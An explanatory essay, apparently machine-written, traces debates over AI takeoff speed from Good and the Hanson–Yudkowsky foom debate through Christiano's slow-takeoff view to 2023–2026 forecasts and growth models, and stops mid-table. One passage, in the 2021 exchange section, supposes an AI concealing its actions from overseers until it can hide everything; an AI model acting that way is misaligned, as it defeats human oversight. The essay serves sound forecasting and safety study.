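# The return of intelligence-explosion views, 2023–2026, and what it shows about the slow-takeoff consensus

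## What the slow-takeoff view claimed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last from days to about a year and leave people little time to react. A slow takeoff would last years, and AI would have large, visible effects on the world before the most powerful systems existed. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. For example, someone can expect human-level AI to arrive in 2060 and still expect the takeoff to last only a week.

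People who work on AI safety care about the difference because it changes what preparation can achieve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay named after the two main disputants, set out the contrast. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments can see what is coming, though no single actor controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, the conventional view might still be that transformative AI is thirty years away just before it arrives. Researchers would have to work out how to keep such a system safe before it existed, without trial and error, and whoever built the first one would decide what happened next.

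### Good's argument

The fast-takeoff view goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought its designers would need to know more about the brain or about thought, and he offered a theory of how brain cells store meaning.

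Good's loop, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems that then contribute more, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. His argument doesn't establish how fast the loop runs. In an example adapted from the Astral Codex Ten essay, an immortal engineer can tinker with his own brain and needs a year to find an improvement worth one IQ point. The next point may take him longer, because he has already used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. The improvements come faster and faster only if the gain in cleverness outweighs the growing difficulty.

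### One project against the world

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about that loop in a long series of blog posts. They called very rapid self-improvement "foom". The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

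Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and works in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea early and a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart fell short because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If that makes UberTool implausible, he saw no better case for a small team of AI minds that improves itself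 and takes over the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what Yudkowsky wanted to call local versus global takeoff. A local takeoff happens inside one project or company, well ahead of everyone else. Hanson listed conditions that make a runaway winner more likely, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that make one less likely, such as information that leaks to competitors. He noted that farming and industry had spread with far less inequality between competitors than the earliest forms of life had, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a factor he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He used recursivity and the way early wins compound to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's laboratory did not.

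Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that when an AI rewrites the algorithms it uses to do the rewriting, the process should either fizzle out quickly or explode. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this argument. Progress would accelerate gently and steadily only if diminishing returns cancelled the gains almost exactly, and he thought hitting such a narrow "keyhole" was unlikely. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he estimated that the whole process would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades or longer.

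### Christiano's test

Hanson's version of gradualism lost some influence because he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. The idea of a "seed AI" that edits its own source code also came to seem dated. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to talk about capability gain in general, and he pointed to Go-playing programs that had improved very fast without anything like a seed AI. In February 2018 the safety researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual view to fit these changes in his essay "Takeoff Speeds".

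The best-known test of the slow-takeoff view is Christiano's prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it did so over two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The prediction therefore requires an intermediate phase in which the economy grows nearly seven times as fast as it does today, and which ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

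The natural way to pass the test is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy on that path might double in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. The four-year doubling would end two years before the one-year doubling began. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, but the test concerns only the growth before that. "Slow" is a strange word for this path, because the world economy would grow eightfold in the seven years from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling.

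Christiano's summary was that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI changes the world before the most powerful systems arrive. The LessWrong essay adds that if AI speeds up research before it reaches human level, human-level AI also arrives sooner, assuming the problem is equally hard either way. Yudkowsky found Christiano's summary disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually predict a later date for AI's big effects than people who expect a fast one.

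The argument behind the prediction is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should already change the world a good deal. Most technologies consist of many small innovations and usually work fairly well with some of them missing. Guns, for example, began as poor competitors to the crossbow and improved through a long series of separate inventions. The LessWrong essay gives two exceptions. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession, and a machine that almost flew was of little use. The atomic bomb had a physical threshold that no amount of extra effort would have removed. AI attracts plenty of effort, so the remaining question is whether intelligence has a threshold like the bomb's.

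The step from chimpanzees to humans is the favourite candidate for a sudden jump in ability. After a modest change in the brain, one species built cities and spacecraft. Christiano replied that natural selection had not mainly favoured chimps for skill at science or technology. A trait under little selection can remain far below its potential, so a small change can improve it enormously. AI companies, he argued, constantly select for usefulness, so they should find easy gains as soon as these appear. Yudkowsky granted that AI developers aim at generality in a way evolution did not. He still took the human case as proof that, for some possible minds, a small design change gives a very wide range of abilities, and he saw no reason to assume that AI research would miss such a change.

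### Counting jumps in past technologies

Around the same time, the research group AI Impacts tried to replace such analogies with a count. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress it was worth. For example, the group found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years on one rating list for chess programs.

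The group found that jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate were rare on measures people cared about. Its investigation was unfinished, but it had verified about five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases. It excluded trivial cases in which a measure went from zero to one because someone had built the first of a thing. The group also reviewed the reasons people had given for expecting AGI to be an exception, including the chimp comparison, the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, and the ease of copying a finished system onto many machines. It found none of them persuasive, but called the matter an open question on which many thinkers disagreed with it.

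The AI Impacts study makes more guarded claims about an intelligence explosion than its reputation as a slow-takeoff document suggests. A feedback loop in which each step comes a little faster than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, so the small number of historical jumps is not evidence against it. AI Impacts relied instead on the observation that positive feedback loops are common but very few come to dominate events. It said it would change its mind if given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models of the loop that implied very fast growth, and researchers after 2023 set out to supply both.

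### The exchange of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed his objections to "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage in a chat channel, and Christiano then joined him. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), remains the fullest debate over the two views.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the step from gradual progress in technology to gradual growth in its impact. A precursor with 95% of the ideas need not have even 10% of the effect. He could find no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Thresholds outside the technology also matter. An AI that can conceal only 95% of what it is doing will wait, and may act once it can conceal everything. Regulation can also hold back weaker systems almost entirely. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes up nearly all of the time. He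 therefore expected world growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI ended the world.

Christiano answered that the examples came from neglected fields. Go programs improved suddenly when a large laboratory, DeepMind, took over from individual programmers, but an industry that has already spent trillions on research leaves few chances for such jumps. In a later session with Yudkowsky, he called it a very strong regularity of big industries that small ideas rarely have big effects without a great deal of further work. On this view, if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier some other system could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off first.

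Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement triggers, on average, *k* further ones. At *k* = 0.999, a single improvement leads to about 1,000 in all before the chain dies out, while at *k* = 1.001 the expected number grows without limit. In this analogy, a tiny change in the machine produces an enormous change in the outcome, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by a month, or an hour. The arithmetic is right, but the analogy leaves out how long a generation takes. At *k* = 1.001, the rate of improvement takes almost 700 generations to double. Neutron generations in a bomb last a tiny fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI research takes weeks, hardly anyone would notice when AI crossed the threshold. An explosion would need a *k* well above 1 or much shorter generations.

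Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into bets and mostly failed. Christiano expected crude coding assistants and then slightly less crude ones. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model of that year, would ramp up quickly to something under $10 million a year in value and then roughly double annually. He thought a year of 10% world growth was very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Some months later they agreed on one bet, about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a mid-decade deadline. Bets were hard to find because, as the Astral Codex Ten essay pointed out, steady growth forever and steady growth until everyone suddenly dies look the same until the end. Steady progress in the meantime is therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's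 view only to the extent that his view made it less likely, and he denied that it did.

Yudkowsky asked in the conversation whether the prediction would change if events ran out of control in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that important assumptions behind the prediction would have failed in that case, and he would not put much stock in it. The economic build-up he had in mind, with trillions of dollars going into AI, takes time. Anyone whose timelines shrink to a few years therefore has less reason to expect a slow takeoff, even if their beliefs about the feedback loop haven't changed.

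### Four claims in one

"Slow takeoff" thus came to stand for at least four claims, and Christiano defended each of them in some form:

- Progress is continuous, meaning that AI improves without sudden jumps.
- Takeoff takes years.
- Large economic effects come before the most powerful systems.
- No single project runs far ahead of the rest.

Whether AI progress is continuous and how fast takeoff happens are separate questions. In an illustration from the Astral Codex Ten essay, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 a few years later changes society completely. Progress is continuous throughout, yet the takeoff lasts only about a year. A growth model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 made this combination of continuous progress and fast takeoff much more familiar. A jump in progress can also occur without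 a takeoff, as in chess in 2007, when a measure of AI ability leapt by five years' worth of progress and no takeoff followed.

A takeoff can also be continuous and last for years but have little economic effect. Suppose a laboratory's systems improve smoothly for five years while regulators keep its self-driving cars off the road and its drugs out of pharmacies. The effect on world output would be very small, and Christiano's test would fail. His test measures the speed of AI progress only through its economic impact, which is a weakness in a test of takeoff speed.

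A single project can pull away from its rivals late in a takeoff that began slowly and in public view. Suppose AI has already doubled world output in four years, and one company leads its rivals by six months. Its AI is 1.4 times as capable as theirs while AI ability doubles every twelve months, but four times as capable once ability doubles every three months. If methods leak as freely as Hanson expected, though, many companies could go through a takeoff of a few months side by side.

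The four claims are all compatible with AI speeding up AI research, and Christiano predicted that it would. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make people and machines together twice as good at further AI progress, that the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit within two years. Christiano's slow takeoff ends in an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In a podcast interview quoted in the LessWrong essay, he said that safety researchers broadly agreed progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about what would happen beforehand. He also allowed that a hard takeoff could happen if people held back from using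 AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

### How much of a consensus

There is limited evidence that slow takeoff was the consensus of those years, although later writers often describe it that way. The philosopher Will MacAskill said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people had stopped making the older argument about an intelligence explosion in a single AI, but that he had no idea how common the different arguments were. The LessWrong essay that reports his remark describes a drop in confidence in sudden jumps but notes that many people still expected them.

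None of the available numbers comes from a proper survey of people working on AI safety. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate. Rafael Harth ran a small survey asking readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky). The median reader moved from 5, the midpoint, before the debate to 7 after it. Christiano himself gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, which nearly matches the Metaculus forecast.

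Perhaps the best evidence of the view's popularity comes from its chief opponent, Yudkowsky. In 2021 he complained of an endless supply of slow-takeoff essays that effective altruists, members of the charitable movement that supplied much of AI safety's funding and staff, kept reading and agreeing with. His complaint suggests that the gradual view was then the respectable default in those circles. But even its leading advocate gave it odds of only two to one, so it was much weaker than a consensus, and one or two arguments could have led many people to change sides.

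From 2023, many of those who had turned to slow takeoff moved back towards fast scenarios. Some critics attributed the earlier turn to social causes, and the return may have had social causes too. New evidence about the feedback loop may have changed people's minds, or they may have been influenced by their employers, their friends and the mood of the field.

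## What the faster scenarios of 2023–2026 claim

Christiano's slow takeoff already ended in an intelligence explosion. The scenarios that brought the idea back after 2023 keep the explosion but shorten or remove the slow years before it. In all of them, progress accelerates because AI takes over AI research. Forecasters differ a good deal on how fast progress then becomes and how confident anyone should be.

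### Davidson's three years

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. The definition of both milestones also requires enough computing power to replace everyone now doing the tasks. Davidson's model gave a median estimate of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

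Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to be covered at some speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) needed to train the more capable AI. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, though he found anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. Rising investment alone would cover that distance in about eight years on a simple calculation, or twelve once he added some bottlenecks. Letting AI automate part of the research on chips and algorithms, and part of the wider economy, cut the twelve years to five. The estimate fell to three years when he ran the model many times with different inputs, because in some runs human-level AI was easy to build or AI research was easy to automate.

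The three years mostly cover the run-up to human-level AI, so the takeoff is faster than the figure suggests. His best guess was that superintelligence, meaning AI far above human level at nearly every cognitive task, would follow in less than a year. Algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the research effort behind it more than tenfold.

AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, about a tenth of the total, if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Christiano had predicted that effects this large would come before the most powerful systems. But Davidson's model tracks what AI could do and leaves out the delay before people use it. When he used his judgment to adjust for these delays, and for jumps in progress that the model can't represent, his median stayed at three years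 and his 80% interval widened to 0.3–20 years.

In the model, shorter timelines also imply a faster takeoff. If human-level AI is easy to build, the distance from 20% to 100% can't be very large. In that case, AI companies will also reach the 20% mark while their largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cover much of the distance by using a larger share. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, so anyone who expected it in the late 2020s had reason, within his framework, to expect a faster takeoff than his median.

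### Why software

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was quite plausible. He argued that companies could then use hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI to do AI research, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought businesses would be slow to adopt the weaker systems that preceded AGI, and he expected the American government to take charge of the final stage of development.

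Davidson's model included better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The later scenarios focus mostly on a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and code for the next AI and runs it on existing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for this focus: AI is quickly getting better at AI research, and software improvements take effect almost at once. A company that finds a better training method can use it on its next model and immediately put that model to work on research, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction before it speeds anything up.

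The existing chips could also support a very large workforce of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. On one test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. These automated researchers would still have to share the company's chips for their experiments.

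Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without causing an intelligence explosion, so a feedback loop alone proves little. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do a growing share, and eventually all, of the work of producing its successor.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, claims that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

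Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, by the paper's estimate, grows about 25-fold. This is because companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and a model of given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. As long as AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI matches the human contribution, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate. The paper predicts that AI will reach that point within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

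Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, close to a doubling every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold. The paper also raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, and the projected growth is still a thousand times larger. The paper rates a century of progress in a decade as more likely than not.

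The large margin is less reassuring if some fields can't turn extra thought into results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the average across fields is what matters, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for fields that stand still. The arithmetic may be right, but a century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would be very different from the century that produced penicillin and jet aircraft.

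The argument does not depend on the software feedback loop, which the paper gives a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress. In the aggressive scenario, which includes the loop, AI research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold in the decade after it matches the human contribution. An industrial explosion would follow, with robots building factories and more robots, but it would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first ones.

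### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the revived view as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The reasoning about takeoff is in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027 and estimates how long three further milestones would take.

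AI 2027 rates each milestone by its progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI help produces as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. For each gap between milestones, the scenario gives a guess of how long people would need to cross it with no AI help and no extra computing power. It then shortens that time using a multiplier that rises between one milestone and the next.

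| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone for people alone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the company's best coder, but much faster and cheaper | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research work | 25 | 19 years (2.3–380) | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) |
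| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) |

With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 superhuman coders for every human researcher, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding then goes about 100 times faster, but research as a whole only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people have to choose them. Much of the gain in research speed comes from using chips better. Because new code is ready almost immediately, the company can give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while. It can also catch bugs before an experiment starts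 and stop failed experiments early.

To become a superhuman researcher, the AI also needs research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The first superhuman coder might already have it. If it doesn't, the company may need new training exercises or a new scientific idea. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would take people about four years without AI help and about four months with it.

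The multiplier of 25 at this milestone depends heavily on judgement. The forecasters first listed ways such an AI could speed up research and multiplied the effects together, which gave 417. They thought that was too high, although they had used the same method for the superhuman coder. Another calculation started with researchers working 30 times as fast. Each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, and informal polls, one of them of six AI safety researchers, suggested that this would limit the gain to about sevenfold. Adjusting upward for more and better workers, and downward because they would all be copies of one another, gave 26. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to 24 after similar adjustments. The close agreement between the last two results is weaker support than it looks, because both include the same guess about how much faster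 research would go if everyone were as good as the best researcher.

The forecast then goes beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that ten years of research effort produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more, an increase of half, produce one as good as its best. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total effort must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34. As the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250, the additional 19 years of human work take about four months.

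The multiplier of 250 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that the best researchers' taste makes research 3.25 times as fast as the median researcher's does. Two more steps of that size multiply the pace by about ten. For the last gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume 95 years of human work, which would take about two months. The median date for superintelligence is later than the date you get by adding up the median gaps, because each gap could turn out far longer than its median but only a little shorter.

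One objection is that tasks AI can't speed up will hold back everything else. If gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and can't be sped up, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments and so learn more from each one. The reply is sound, but it depends on AI's research taste becoming far better than that of the best human researchers. They assume room for at least a thousandfold improvement, and their only support for this is the small survey, salary differences and general arguments about the limits of intelligence.

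*AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligence will "most likely" follow the superhuman coder within a year, but its median estimate is thirteen months and its 80% interval runs past 2100. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and presents this as unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's announcement, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were mostly later.

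The forecast is much more aggressive than Davidson's, though both use the same feedback loop. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's forthcoming work gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Their own three median gaps add up to 118 years of human work, done in about a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people working without extra chips would make much slower progress than the field does now, but the difference is still very large.

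In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, a few months before the supplement's median. Some economic effects come first. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and by July 2027 companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. But OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. It waits four months after building its superhuman coder to release a cheaper version to the public in July.

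OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind. By August 2027 the leading Chinese project is only two months behind, but its AI speeds up research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. At OpenBrain's pace, two months of research equals about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

### Twenty-two authors in 2026

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is more cautious, and its 22 authors are much better known. They include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. When they wrote, AI was already producing most of the code inside the companies that build it.

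In their account, better AI expands the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. The authors discuss several things that could slow this loop down:

- Good ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps simply take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

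They think the loop could overcome all of these problems, but they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in places indirect. They have no direct evidence on the last problem.

Their main projection is that AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, if the returns to research effort stay where recent estimates put them and nothing else gets in the way. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one about 76% as long as the one before. The same mathematics eventually gives infinite progress in finite time, but they rule this out because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

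Chan and colleagues say that AI is on track to automate most AI research work within a few years, and that people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Even if gains reach that level, AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

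### The four claims again

The new scenarios mostly keep the claim that progress is continuous. Davidson assumes it outright. In *AI 2027*, two research breakthroughs arrive in March 2027, but the multiplier on AI research speed only rises from 3 in January to 4. It then reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. No single discovery about intelligence causes the speedup. On this point Christiano's side of the old debate has largely won, even among people who expect the whole process to take a year.

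The claim that large economic effects come first has held up much worse. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Automating it would also give those companies a major advantage over competitors. In 2021, Yudkowsky also expected little growth beforehand, but his reason was that regulation and other obstacles would hold back weaker systems.

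World output could still pass Christiano's test in such a world. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2028, but robots and factories take years to build. Output might then double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. His prediction would come true, even though superintelligence had arrived before the large economic effects that were supposed to precede it.

The authors disagree more about whether one project will run far ahead. *AI 2027* says one will. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but add that a balance of power could be preserved if AI abilities spread to others. As in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, much depends on how easily methods leak.

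| Scenario | Progress is continuous | Takeoff takes years | Large economic effects come first | No project runs far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Kept, as an assumption | Partly kept: about 3 years up to human level, then under a year to superintelligence | Partly kept: AI could add $10 trillion a year first, but use may lag | Not a focus of the forecast |
| "Situational Awareness" | Kept: extends past trends | Rejected: a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Mostly rejected: businesses adopt weaker AI slowly | Mostly rejected: expects a government-led American project |
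| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Mostly kept: extends past trends | Left open: a century of technology in under a decade, possibly faster | Mostly rejected: research surges first and industry follows | Left open: warns that power could become concentrated |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly kept: breakthroughs, but no large jump in the pace | Rejected: about a year | Rejected: the best models stay inside the company | Rejected: the leader's advantage grows |
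| Chan and colleagues | Mostly kept: each generation helps build the next | Rejected as a safe assumption: years of progress could take months | Mostly rejected: AI research may be automated before most other work | Left open: a modest lead could become decisive |

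## Growth models of a software-only feedback loop

When AI improves AI, progress speeds up only if the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more. Growth models borrowed from economics turn this into an exact condition.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

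dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 at λ = 0.6, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research staff would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, the percentage falls as technology advances. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

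To apply the equation to AI, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and does it as well as people do. A company that devotes computing power C to research then has a workforce of

L = C × A

If the company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this workforce into Jones's equation gives

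dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if the company's number of chips is fixed. Every time efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this condition in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth speeds up when r is above 1. Suppose λ = 1 and r = 1.5. When cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles one and a half times, so the AI workforce becomes 2.8 times as large. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much new work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time the previous doubling took. If r is 0.7 instead, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold and the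 next doubling takes over 20% longer than the previous one.

The derivation shows that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, but growth can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The equations don't determine whether it will, because they leave the values of λ and β open. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from historical evidence that it could.

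### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 1, the company's chips stay fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research effort (r) | First three doublings | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4, 3.2 and 2.5 months | 2 weeks | 17–18 months |
| 1 | 4, 4 and 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
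| 0.7 | 4, 5.4 and 7.2 months | almost 5 years | almost 18 years |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. After 17–18 months, efficiency is a thousand times higher and progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Two months later the formula gives infinite efficiency, which nobody expects, so it is only useful for the period before some limit takes over. At r = 0.7, efficiency never stops improving, but the feedback weakens and progress becomes slower than in the first few months after automation.

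The projection by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half, has the same form with slightly different numbers. Both examples leave out two important constraints, the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas and any limit on how far efficiency can rise.

### Experiments and a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden add both complications in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, research requires thinking and experiments. They hold experiment compute fixed and give the two inputs equal weight, so 100 times as much thinking raises the research input only tenfold. Because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way (λ = 0.6), that tenfold increase makes progress only about four times as fast.

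These changes make the loop much less explosive at any given r. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, and r again at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.79 times. If the first doubling took four months, as in the worked example, the pace would take four and a half years to become ten times higher, and by then efficiency would have risen ten-billion-fold. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but people who agree on r can still disagree widely about how quickly it accelerates.

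The model also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though less and less efficiently. If research instead needs both in fixed proportions, a larger AI workforce without more experiments would soon add almost nothing.

Davidson and Houlden chose ranges for four inputs and ran the model many times with values drawn from them:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
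| Initial speedup of software progress from full automation | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at that point | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6–16 | 11 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of AI researchers | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 |

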